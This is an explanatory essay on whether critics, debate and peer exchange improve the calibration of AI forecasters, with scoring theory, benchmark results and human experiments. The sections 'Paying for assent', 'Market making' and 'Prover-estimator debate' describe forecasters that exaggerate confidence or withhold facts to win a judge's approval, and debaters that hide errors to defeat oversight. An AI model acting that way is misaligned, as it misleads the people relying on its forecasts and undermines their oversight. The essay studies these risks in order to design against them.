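# Does making AI systems justify forecasts to a critic improve their calibration?

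## The question and how calibration is measured

A probabilistic forecast states how likely an event is. AI systems built on large language models now make such forecasts about elections, prices, wars and court cases, and they usually give a rationale, the written reasons for the forecast. A critic can object to the rationale, and the forecaster can then revise. The critic may be the same model on a second pass, another model or a person. People hope this exchange improves calibration, the match between stated probabilities and what happens. That is hard to test because a forecaster can respond to criticism by reconsidering the forecast or just by defending it better.

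Take a question that Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI bots, posed in early 2026: would OpenAI file an initial registration statement for a public share offering before March 15? Imagine a bot that answers 30% in mid-January. Its rationale is that the press describes preparations for a listing, investors are keen, and two months remain. A critic objects that these are signs that the company will list at some point, and that the rationale treats them as signs that it will file within two months. How often do companies at this stage move so fast? The bot has no good answer and goes down to 10%. (The question is real, the exchange invented.)

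The hopeful reading is that the objection exposed an assumption about timing that the bot had never examined, and that the new number is better as a result. The critic may also have been wrong, and the bot may have changed its forecast only because it was pressed. The same bot could instead have reread the same news reports, found more reasons for 30%, and written a longer rationale that left the number unchanged and the reader more convinced. Reasons produced to defend an answer already chosen, which did not lead to that answer, are rationalizations, and in writing they can look just like reasons that did.

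A rationale can sometimes reveal a forecast's weakness without a critic. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from July 2026, describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. In its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", so its forecast probably added little to the market's own. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and therefore has a stake in the comparison with AI, but the quoted statement is useful regardless of who reports it.

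Telling a good revision from a bad one takes many forecasts and a way of scoring them. If OpenAI did not file by March 15, then 10% was closer than 30%, but that doesn't show 10% was the better forecast, because events given a 30% chance should fail to happen 70% of the time.

### The scores, and Murphy's decomposition

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds at other probabilities. An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities that are too extreme, such as 90% for events that happen 70% of the time and 10% for events that happen 30% of the time. An underconfident forecaster gives probabilities that are too close to 50%.

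Good calibration alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster who knows that half of all questions of a certain kind end in yes can answer 50% every time and be perfectly calibrated, without giving any information about which ones will. Such forecasts lack resolution, which is how well the probabilities separate events that happen from events that don't.

The Brier score takes in both. It is the mean squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

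Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better, zero is perfect, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. (Some older studies add up the error on both outcomes, yes and no, so their scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large.) Log loss, the other common measure, is the mean negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily. With natural logarithms, the penalty when an event doesn't happen is 2.3 for a forecast of 90%, 4.6 for 99%, and infinite for 100%, whereas the Brier penalty for a single forecast never exceeds 1.

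Under either measure, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe, which is not true of a simple count of right and wrong answers. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an event whose true probability is 60%. Alice says 60% and Bob says 100%. Both are in effect predicting yes, so both are right 60% of the time, but Alice has the better expected Brier score, 0.24 to Bob's 0.40.

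In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts. Sort the forecasts into groups by the probability stated. For each group k, let n_k be the number of forecasts, p_k the stated probability and f_k the share of events that happened, and let f be the share that happened overall. Then:

Brier = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − f_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term is calibration error, the second is resolution (subtracted because more of it is better), and the third is uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so a critic can't change it. It is largest when half the events happen.

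Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to 50 events, of which 35 happen, and 10% to another 50, of which 15 happen. In both groups the stated probability is 20 points off, so the calibration error is 0.2², or 0.04. The groups' frequencies, 70% and 30%, are each 20 points from the overall 50%, so resolution is also 0.04. The Brier score adds calibration error and subtracts resolution, so the two cancel and the score is 0.25, the same as for a forecaster who always says 50%. The table shows this forecaster's results with three different critics.

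| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before criticism: 90% and 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Critic A moves them to 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Critic B moves them all to 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Critic C gets events re-sorted: 45 of 50 happen at 90%, 5 of 50 at 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

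Critic B made the forecasts perfectly calibrated but removed all the information in them. If a study reported only calibration, B would look as good as A, and if it reported only Brier scores, B would appear to have changed nothing. Critic A improved the forecasts, but a statistical recalibration fitted on past results would also lower 90% to 70%, without anyone reading a rationale. Only critic C had to read the rationales, because moving particular events from one group to the other requires objections that differ from question to question and are right more often than not.

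How much each kind of critic can improve forecasts depends on the forecaster. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the text of 3,000 settled questions from the betting market Polymarket. For Claude Opus, on events from after its training data ended, calibration error was 0.012, resolution 0.034 and uncertainty 0.215, which gives a Brier score of 0.193. A critic of type A who removed all miscalibration would lower that to 0.181. Any further improvement would have to come from better telling likely events from unlikely ones. On older events, which might have been in its training data, the model's calibration was worse (0.023) but its resolution was better (0.048), so calibration and resolution can move in opposite directions.

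Instead of Murphy's term, many papers report expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, unsquared and with larger groups counting for more. Like Murphy's term, it can be low even when a forecaster is less accurate overall. On Prophet Arena, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built from live prediction markets, the model Llama-4-Scout was better calibrated than the market prices, with a calibration error of 0.060 against 0.069, but its forecasts were clearly worse overall, with a Brier score of 0.219 against 0.187.

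### Four arrangements, and the control they need

Researchers have used critics in several ways. The simplest is self-critique, in which a model criticizes its own forecast and then revises it. This takes little compute, but the objections come from the model that made the forecast and are usually based on the same evidence. In peer exchange, several forecasters read one another's forecasts and rationales, then revise their own. This can give them new evidence, but it can also lead them to copy one another.

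In a debate, two sides argue for opposing answers assigned in advance. A judge, who may be a person or another model, then picks an answer or states a probability. The debaters try to win even if they would have given a different answer when asked directly, so the probability of interest is often the judge's.

Training on a judge's approval changes the model itself. The judge scores each forecast together with its rationale, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored well. If the judge scores forecasts before the outcome is known, the judge can reward only what looks like a good forecast, and the model may learn to write rationales that please the judge.

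Studies of these arrangements can therefore measure different things. They may record how often a judge picks the right answer, how much a rationale changes its reader's view, or whether the final probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Only the last measures calibration, since a judge who picks the right answer more often may still be overconfident, and a persuasive rationale may make its readers' views less accurate.

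Whatever the measure, a fair test needs a comparison group that puts in the same effort without a critic. A forecaster who faces a critic also gets a second look at the question, more room to reason, perhaps more searches, and nearly always more attempts. Any of these might help by itself. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored teams of bots head to head against ten of its professional forecasters, on a scale where zero means equal performance and a negative score means the bots did worse. The top bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 when their forecasts were pooled, without reading one another's reasons. The differences are noisy, but if those bots had exchanged critiques before the pooling, readers would naturally have credited the critiques for the better scores.

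Self-critique should be compared with the average of fresh answers from the same model, using as many answers as the critique took model calls. Peer exchange should be compared with the average of the same forecasters' predictions before they read one another's, ideally after each has had equal time to reconsider alone. Debate should be compared with a judge who has the same time and facts but hears no opposing advocates, and training on approval should be compared with an equal amount of training on outcomes. Controls need to match information as well as effort, because a critic who mentions a news report adds information, and a control group without that report will do worse for that reason alone.

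The standard prompt for the bots that Metaculus itself runs already asks for the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in no and one that ends in yes, followed by a rationale and then a probability. This is a mild form of self-criticism, so adding a critic to such a bot is a smaller change than adding one to a bot that initially gives only a probability.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

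ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Every two weeks it issues 500 yes-or-no questions about the future, half generated from data series such as stock prices and half drawn from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. It scores forecasts with Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better. In October 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and that Cassi's ranked above them on market questions. However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in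 2024. Good Judgment objects that they also worked largely alone and with little updating, so the human baseline leaves out most of the mutual criticism that superforecasters normally rely on. A more recent contest gave a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the Metaculus professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within the noise, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

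Market prices are a harder standard. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recomputed ForecastBench's market scores as of August 11, 2026 for the 527 entries with enough settled questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate. The comparison used the price on the day the forecast was due, which was ten days newer than the price the benchmark supplies, so the test is slightly harsh. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard also failed to beat the older price, which they could have matched by copying. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to a demonstrable advantage, each with a Brier score about 0.02 better than the market's. Some models do seem to copy. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices in its prompt. On an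 index where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, Dominus reports that the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, so a critic would seem very helpful just by quoting the price.

These rankings measure overall accuracy and do not separate calibration from resolution. Where researchers have measured calibration directly, models tend to be overconfident, though the size of the error varies enormously with the task. The strong models that Yang and colleagues tested in 2025 mostly had calibration errors of 0.05 or less, better than the market's, on questions that were three-quarters sport and came with market prices attached. Li and colleagues cite a test by Lukas Nel from the same year in which frontier models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the exchange Kalshi. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*,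 most winning forecasting bots average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap the extremes, which suggests that their builders do not trust the raw numbers. Models' forecasts about their own abilities can be far worse. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose open conjectures in geometric analysis and stated its chance of settling each. It gave 62% on average and solved 9 of 87, for a Brier score of 0.351. The ranking was still informative, since a solved problem had received a higher probability than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. The poor score came almost entirely from calibration error. A forecaster who knew only the overall success rate and said 10% every time would have scored about 0.09.

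## Theory: when an exchange with a critic can improve a forecast

It is hard to see how several copies of one model could improve a forecast by discussing documents they have all read. Two theoretical arguments formalize this doubt. Their mathematics is sound, but both rest on assumptions that would not hold with a useful critic.

### The martingale argument

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, studied multi-agent debate, in which several agents, usually copies of one language model, answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. No agent is assigned a side, so this is peer exchange. In their mathematical model, an agent's belief consists of a weight for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After every round, each agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that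 answer, including itself.

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question whose correct answer is yes. Each starts with a weight of 3 on yes and 2 on no, so its belief in yes is 60%. Each agent then adds the five answers to its weights. On average, three of the five say yes, which moves the weights to 6 and 4 and leaves the belief at 60%. If all five say yes, the belief rises to 80%, and if all say no, it falls to 30%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, it stays at exactly 60%. A process whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale whenever the agents whose answers it sees believe in that answer, on average, as strongly as it does.

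This martingale resembles a harmless one that describes any rational forecaster. Such a forecaster cannot expect the next piece of evidence to raise their forecast, because they should then have raised it already. But evidence does, on average, raise the probability of whatever is true. Suppose a forecaster at 50% consults a source that is right 80% of the time. If the event is going to happen, the forecast will rise to 80% four times out of five and fall to 20% otherwise, for an average of 68%. In the model of Choi and colleagues, the average probability of the true answer does not rise, so the agents learn nothing.

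The exchange makes probability forecasts worse on average. In the example, each agent's squared error before the exchange is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. Afterwards, the expected squared error is 0.16 plus the variance of the new belief, 0.012, or 0.172. Averaging the five forecasts doesn't remove this noise, because all five agents saw the same answers and moved to the same number. Later evidence will also change their beliefs less, because each agent's total weight has doubled from 5 to 10.

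Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on seven benchmarks. A single answer was right 72% of the time, a majority vote over the five first answers 77%, and the best variant of the exchange 74%. On arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time before the exchange but only 67% after five rounds in which every copy read every other copy's answers, compared with 81% for a single answer. An exchange can therefore make answers much less accurate, which the martingale does not predict. All these figures are shares of right answers, so they give no direct evidence about calibration.

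The weak point of the argument is the updating rule. The agents count answers and ignore reasons, so a good objection moves them exactly as far as a bad one. Anyone considering a critic wants to know whether good objections move a forecaster further than bad ones, but this rule excludes that possibility. When Choi and colleagues gave correct answers an advantage, by adding a rule that any agent that reached the correct answer kept it, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. Nobody can apply that rule to a forecast, because the outcome is unknown, so a critic would have to get the same effect by argument.

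### The data processing inequality

The other argument comes from information theory. The mutual information of two quantities, written I(X;Y), measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. This result, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), is called the data processing inequality.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) applies the data processing inequality to discussions among agents. Let E be the evidence, O⁰ what the agents write first, O¹ what they write after reading O⁰, and so on. If each round depends only on the one before, then I(E;O¹) ≤ I(E;O⁰), so further discussion cannot add information about the evidence. Shin lists four conditions: the agents share the same parameters, they see the evidence only at the start, each round depends only on the previous round, and the procedure for combining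 answers treats all agents alike.

This bound limits information about the evidence, but a forecaster needs information about the event. A one-page summary of a long dossier omits most of its contents but may still include everything the forecast needs. The bound also assumes that the system sees the evidence only once. Forecasting systems can easily put the documents back into the prompt at each round, and Shin says explicitly that the bound does not cover systems that do this.

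*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) states the inequality for the correct answer itself. It compares one agent that has the full context C with agents that receive only messages M derived from C, and concludes that the best answer computable from C is at least as good as the best from M. That is true, but it doesn't cover a critic who has read something outside C. *PACE* (2026) adds that in practice such arguments hold only if both sides have the same reasoning budget and the single agent's reasoning doesn't get worse as its context grows.

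More basically, the inequality ignores the limits of computation. Suppose a forecaster has read in one document that a bill lapses unless parliament votes on it by June 30, and in another that parliament goes into recess on June 20 and the bill is not on the agenda before then. Together these facts nearly settle the question, but a forecaster who hasn't connected them may still give the bill a 40% chance of passing. A critic who connects them improves the forecast a great deal without adding any information in Shannon's sense. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the general point that more computation can help extract what fixed data already imply, without adding to the information in the data.

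Calibration can also improve without new information about any event, because recalibration can correct overconfident forecasts. The inequality limits only the resolution of a perfect reasoner's forecasts.

### What a bare number can carry

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, use Shin's argument to claim that agents who exchange only probabilities cannot gain information about the outcome, so they have to exchange rationales. This claim is too strong. It would hold if an agent's second forecast depended only on its first, but the second also depends on the other agents' probabilities, which depend on evidence the agent has not seen.

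In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two people with the same prior can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their probabilities and revising after each announcement. If each could have observed only finitely many things, they agree after finitely many steps.

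Suppose Anna and Ben both start at 50%, and each has a private source that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Anna gets a yes from her source, so she announces 80% without giving reasons. Ben can work out her source's answer from that number alone. If he also got a yes, the odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, and he should go to 94%. If he got a no, he should return to 50%. Using Anna's forecast this way lowers his expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.12.

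If Anna and Ben had instead read the same source without Ben knowing it, they would always agree. Ben would still go to 94% each time, but he would be right only 80% of the time, and his expected Brier score would rise from 0.16 to 0.18. A rationale from Anna would have prevented this by showing him that her evidence was the same as his.

Exchanging probabilities also sometimes conveys no information. If two coins are tossed, and Anna sees one and Ben the other, both will keep giving a 50% probability that the coins match, however many times they exchange forecasts. If they told each other what they had seen, they would know whether the coins match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recognized that people who exchange probabilities will agree, but not always on the probability that their pooled evidence supports.

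### Shared evidence and shared errors

How much forecasters can gain from one another depends on how far their errors coincide. Li, Tao and colleagues derive this for a simple case. Let agent j's error be

ε_j = ρ ε_pub + (1 − ρ) ε_j,priv

Here ε_pub comes from evidence that every agent has, ε_j,priv comes from evidence that only agent j has, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of common evidence. Assume that the public error and all the private errors are uncorrelated, and that every private error has the same variance. Two agents then have only the public part in common, so the covariance of their errors is ρ²σ²_pub. The variance of each agent's error is ρ²σ²_pub + (1 − ρ)²σ²_priv. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

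Corr(ε_i, ε_j) = ρ²σ²_pub / (ρ²σ²_pub + (1 − ρ)²σ²_priv)

The table gives values for equal variances, along with what they mean for an average of three agents.

| Share of common evidence, ρ | Correlation of two agents' errors | Error variance of a three-agent average, as a share of one agent's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

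Three agents that share all their evidence are no better than one, and agents that share three quarters of it are nearly as redundant.

Two of the simplifications make private evidence look better than it is. First, the formula treats private errors as independent, but copies of one model tend to misread different documents in the same way. If the private errors had a correlation of 0.6, the overall correlation at ρ = 0.5 would be 0.8 instead of 0.5. Using different models may not help much, since Kim and others, cited by Li, Tao and colleagues, found strongly correlated errors across providers. Second, the formula ignores that an agent that reads half the documents will usually make larger errors than one that reads them all. The exchange has to offset those larger errors before it can improve the forecast. Li, Tao and colleagues did get better forecasts from agents with partly private documents,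 using their InfoDelphi system.

### Paying for assent

So far the forecaster has wanted to be right. Suppose instead that its reward depends partly on whether the critic accepts the forecast.

A forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance gets its best expected Brier score, 0.24, by reporting 60%. If it reports 90%, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. This is worse by 0.09, the square of the 0.3 difference between the report and the belief. But if critics find a confident forecast with a crisp rationale more convincing than a hesitant one, and the bonus for convincing them is worth more than 0.09, the forecaster will report 90%.

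Even small bonuses distort forecasts, because the expected penalty for exaggerating grows with the square of the exaggeration, so a slight exaggeration is barely penalized. If every extra 10 points of stated probability adds 0.02 to the expected bonus, the forecaster does best by reporting a probability 10 points above its true belief. It would then satisfy its critics while being miscalibrated on every such question.

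The forecaster can mislead a critic without stating anything false. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a reader initially gives a claim a 10% probability. One fact would raise this to 40%, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, would lower it to 20%. An informant knows both facts. If the reader pays according to how valuable the information seems after reading it, the informant earns more by withholding the second fact. The first fact, though true, then makes the reader's forecast worse, moving it from 10 points below the probability that the full evidence supports to 20 points above it.

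### Market making

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a training procedure that would remove the incentive for this kind of withholding. It uses two models and a human judge. One model, the market maker, predicts what probability the judge will give after hearing all the arguments. The other, the trader, produces an argument meant to move the judge as far as possible from that prediction. They repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing. Training rewards the market maker for coming close to the judge's final view, and the trader for the movement it causes at each step.

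In the example above, a starting prediction of 10% would give the trader a reason to bring up the first fact, and a prediction of 40% would give the trader a reason to bring up the second. The only stable prediction is 20%, so training should teach the market maker to predict 20% before it hears any argument. Similarly, if a trader can bet on a price and then push it, but no available push is profitable, the price already reflects all of those pushes.

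The trader must optimize only for its next step, which Hubinger calls myopia. A trader that planned ahead would reveal its evidence in small pieces to collect a reward for each. Hubinger thinks this kind of myopia may be easier to enforce than the kind ordinary debate needs, but no one has shown this yet.

For forecasting, the bigger weakness is that the market maker learns to predict what the judge will finally believe rather than the event itself. If judges who have heard everything become 90% confident of events that happen 70% of the time, a perfectly trained market maker will say 90%. Hubinger concedes that false arguments may convince people more than true ones do, and hopes that letting the trader cross-examine earlier versions of itself would expose lies. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, who extend the design beyond yes-or-no questions, found that nobody will make a correct argument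 if it is easy to rebut and answering the rebuttal takes more effort than the reward justifies. Forecasts that rest on long or technical evidence would therefore be at a disadvantage with any critic whose time is limited.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues tested the exchange without the training in *From Competition to Coordination* (2025). The same model played both roles for up to ten rounds, on questions about facts, ethics and common sense. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points on average for the Qwen models, but two open-weight models from OpenAI lost accuracy on four of the five datasets. The experiment compared the results with the model's own first answer, so the gains may come from the extra attempts. It also measured only accuracy, not calibration.

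### Prover-estimator debate

In a debate with assigned sides, one debater can break a claim into many smaller ones, and the opponent then picks one to attack. Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can exploit this by hiding the error where neither side can find it, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, a debater can claim that a large product of two primes is itself prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say that each range contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that one of the statements about the ranges is false, but neither can feasibly find out which. A forecast can have the same problem when its rationale has so many plausible steps that a critic can tell something is wrong but not where.

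In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have the critic answer with probabilities instead. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down further, and Bob gives probabilities for the new parts. Alice gains if these imply a shift in the direction she named and loses if they imply a shift the other way, and Bob's payoff is the opposite of hers. The stakes grow with each round, and in the last round a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

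Bob no longer has to find the error. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, he can give each a 90% chance of being true and still reject the conclusion, which requires all ten to be true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate for it is probably only 10 points off and she gains little.

Bob's task resembles calibration but is stricter. He does well if Alice cannot predict the direction of his errors from anything she can compute, while ordinary calibration requires only that nobody can predict it from the stated probability alone. For example, events given a 70% chance might happen 70% of the time overall, but much more often in questions about courts than in questions about elections. A critic rewarded as Alice is would look for such patterns, and a forecaster trained against her would have to remove them.

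Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a suitable argument can win against any Bob. They also prove that, against a dishonest Alice, Bob has a strategy that wins on average and needs computing effort comparable to hers, although the effort grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step. The proof uses the true answers to construct this strategy, so it doesn't show how to find it, and training would have to discover it.

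A suitable argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims cannot greatly change the conclusion. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, most of the evidence still supports the drug even if a few of those studies turn out to be wrong. An argument with ten steps that must all hold is much less stable, because a 5% doubt about each step can add up to a 50% doubt about the conclusion. Honest arguments that have no stable form lose the debate. (In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the original definition of stability that affected the main theorem.) Barnes, commenting on the announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, admired the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of how serious the obfuscation problem is.

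As with market making, forecasts are scored by a human judge rather than against the outcome of the event. The outcome can replace the judge in the scoring, but only once it is known. Designs that use a judge matter most for questions that resolve too late to train on.

### The argumentative theory of reasoning

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly for argument, to help people persuade others and avoid being persuaded by bad reasons. This would explain why people who reason alone mostly find support for what they already think. An advocate needs one-sided reasons, and can start with weak ones and improve them when someone objects. Listeners have to be more careful, so we would expect people to judge other people's reasons more strictly than their own.

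About one person in ten solves the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, alone. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, about three quarters of groups solved it through discussion. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues showed people their own earlier arguments as if they came from someone else. More than half of those who did not notice rejected the arguments, and they rejected bad ones more often than good ones.

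Applied to forecasting, the theory predicts that forecasters who critique their own forecasts will mostly find more reasons for their original estimate, and will become more confident without becoming more accurate. Discussion among people who already agree should push them further in the same direction. The best critic would be someone who holds a different view from the forecaster and wants to get the answer right.

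The most serious objection for forecasting is that groups have succeeded largely on problems with a demonstrable answer. Once one member of a group has seen the solution to the Wason task, the others can check it. Nobody can demonstrate on the day of a forecast that 10% is better than 30%. People are also biased when they evaluate evidence. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the study that favoured their own side more convincing. Other critics of the theory doubt its evolutionary story because solitary reasoning is plainly useful for planning, but the theory's predictions about exchanges with a critic could hold even if that story were wrong.

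It is less clear whether any of this applies to language models, which have learned from human arguments but have no such evolutionary history. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge claims about little-known technologies before and after reading arguments by a stronger model. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% when they read both sides, but did not improve when they read only one. This fits the idea that people evaluate arguments fairly well if they can compare them. Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Judges also deliberated in panels. When the panel's judges were similar, those in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong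 ones. In diverse panels, the opposite happened.

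## Laboratory experiments on people who must give reasons

If people mostly look for support for what they already think, asking them for reasons should improve their calibration little, but asking them for reasons against their own view should help. Psychologists tested this three decades before Mercier and Sperber published their theory. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people become overconfident by justifying an answer after they have picked it. Their paper is the usual source for the advice to "consider the opposite", or think of reasons why one might be wrong. The experiments support that advice, but less strongly than its popularity suggests.

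### The reasons-for-confidence experiments

Participants answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. They picked an answer and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right.

In Experiment 1, 73 paid volunteers answered ten questions in this ordinary way. For each of ten more questions, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option, including vague memories and gut feelings, and rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7. They then chose an answer and stated a probability. Koriat and colleagues excluded five people who had left out some probabilities or misused the scale, which left 68.

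Listing reasons cut the calibration error from 0.022 to 0.005 and the Brier score from 0.246 to 0.209. A perfect statistical recalibration of the ordinary answers would have lowered the Brier score only to 0.224, so listing reasons seems to have improved more than calibration. Resolution doubled, from 0.009 to 0.018, and the share of right answers rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, but neither gain was statistically significant. The higher share of right answers also lowered the Brier score's uncertainty term. Forecasters normally can't change this term, but here the event is "my answer is right", and people can switch answers.

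Practice might explain the improvement in this experiment, because everyone answered the ordinary questions first. Participants may also have improved just because they thought for longer. The extra task took about three minutes per question, whereas people usually answer 50 ordinary questions in about 15 minutes, according to Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*.

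The 200 new volunteers in Experiment 2 first answered 30 ordinary questions. For another 30, they chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then gave a probability. One group wrote the best reason for their answer, another the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. The table compares each group's ordinary answers with those it gave after writing reasons. An asterisk marks a significant change.

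| Reasons written | Right answers | Mean confidence | Overconfidence, in points | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: all reasons for and against (68 people) | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7%* | 9.1 → 2.8* | 0.022 → 0.005* |
| Experiment 2: one supporting (66) | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| Experiment 2: one contradicting (55) | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009* |
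| Experiment 2: one of each (68) | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

In an experiment by Koriat and colleagues, writing a supporting reason did not change people's calibration, presumably because they had already thought of one. Writing a contradicting reason improved calibration. Writing both kinds of reason had no significant effect, which surprised the researchers, but calibration error fell by 0.006 both in this group and in the group that wrote only a contradicting reason. The researchers compared each group only with its own ordinary answers, so their data don't show that writing both works less well than writing only a contradicting reason.

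The contradicting group began with 66 people, but 11 of them wrote only or mostly supporting reasons despite the instructions. They were left out, but the effect stayed significant when they were included. Their responses show how hard people find it to object to their own answer.

The order of the steps probably doesn't explain why the benefit shrank in Experiment 2, where people chose an answer before listing reasons instead of after, as in Experiment 1. In a follow-up, Koriat and colleagues had 44 more people write one reason for each option before choosing, and this group's calibration was no better than on ordinary questions, although some people may have silently chosen first. Koriat and colleagues thought thoroughness mattered more. People in Experiment 1 had to list every objection they could find, but when people wrote just one supporting reason and one objection, the objection often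 only qualified the supporting reason.

Practice does not explain the results either, since calibration did not improve steadily from one set of questions to the next. Extra effort is harder to rule out. The supporting group did not benefit from its extra work, but writing one sentence takes much less work than listing for three minutes. In Experiment 1, every group that spent those three minutes was also looking for objections.

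Koriat and colleagues also found that having to list objections made people less confident in general, but no more so when their objections were strong than when they were weak. In Experiment 1, confidence correlated 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, but −0.02 with the strength of the first reason against it. Listing objections seems to have worked mostly like a critic who moves every extreme forecast towards 50%, which recalibration can do without any reasons.

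### Better judgment, or a hint to lower the number

Three years later, Fischhoff and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, offered a less flattering explanation: people don't normally list reasons against their own answers, so they might take the request as a hint to lower their confidence. The team tried a method without such a hint, in which 175 people sorted 50 questions into three to six piles by how sure they felt and then gave each pile a probability. Overconfidence stayed at 11 to 14 points, and people were still wrong about a fifth of the time when they said they were certain.

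*The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report of a project at Perceptronics, where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff worked, describes another attempt to avoid hinting to people that they should doubt themselves. Ruth Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein showed some people a question with one possible answer, to be judged true or false, and others the same question with two. Those who saw two answers were better calibrated, even without such a hint. But when participants went on to list supporting and contradicting reasons, their calibration did not improve. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, cite two other studies in which researchers had trouble reproducing the 1980 result.

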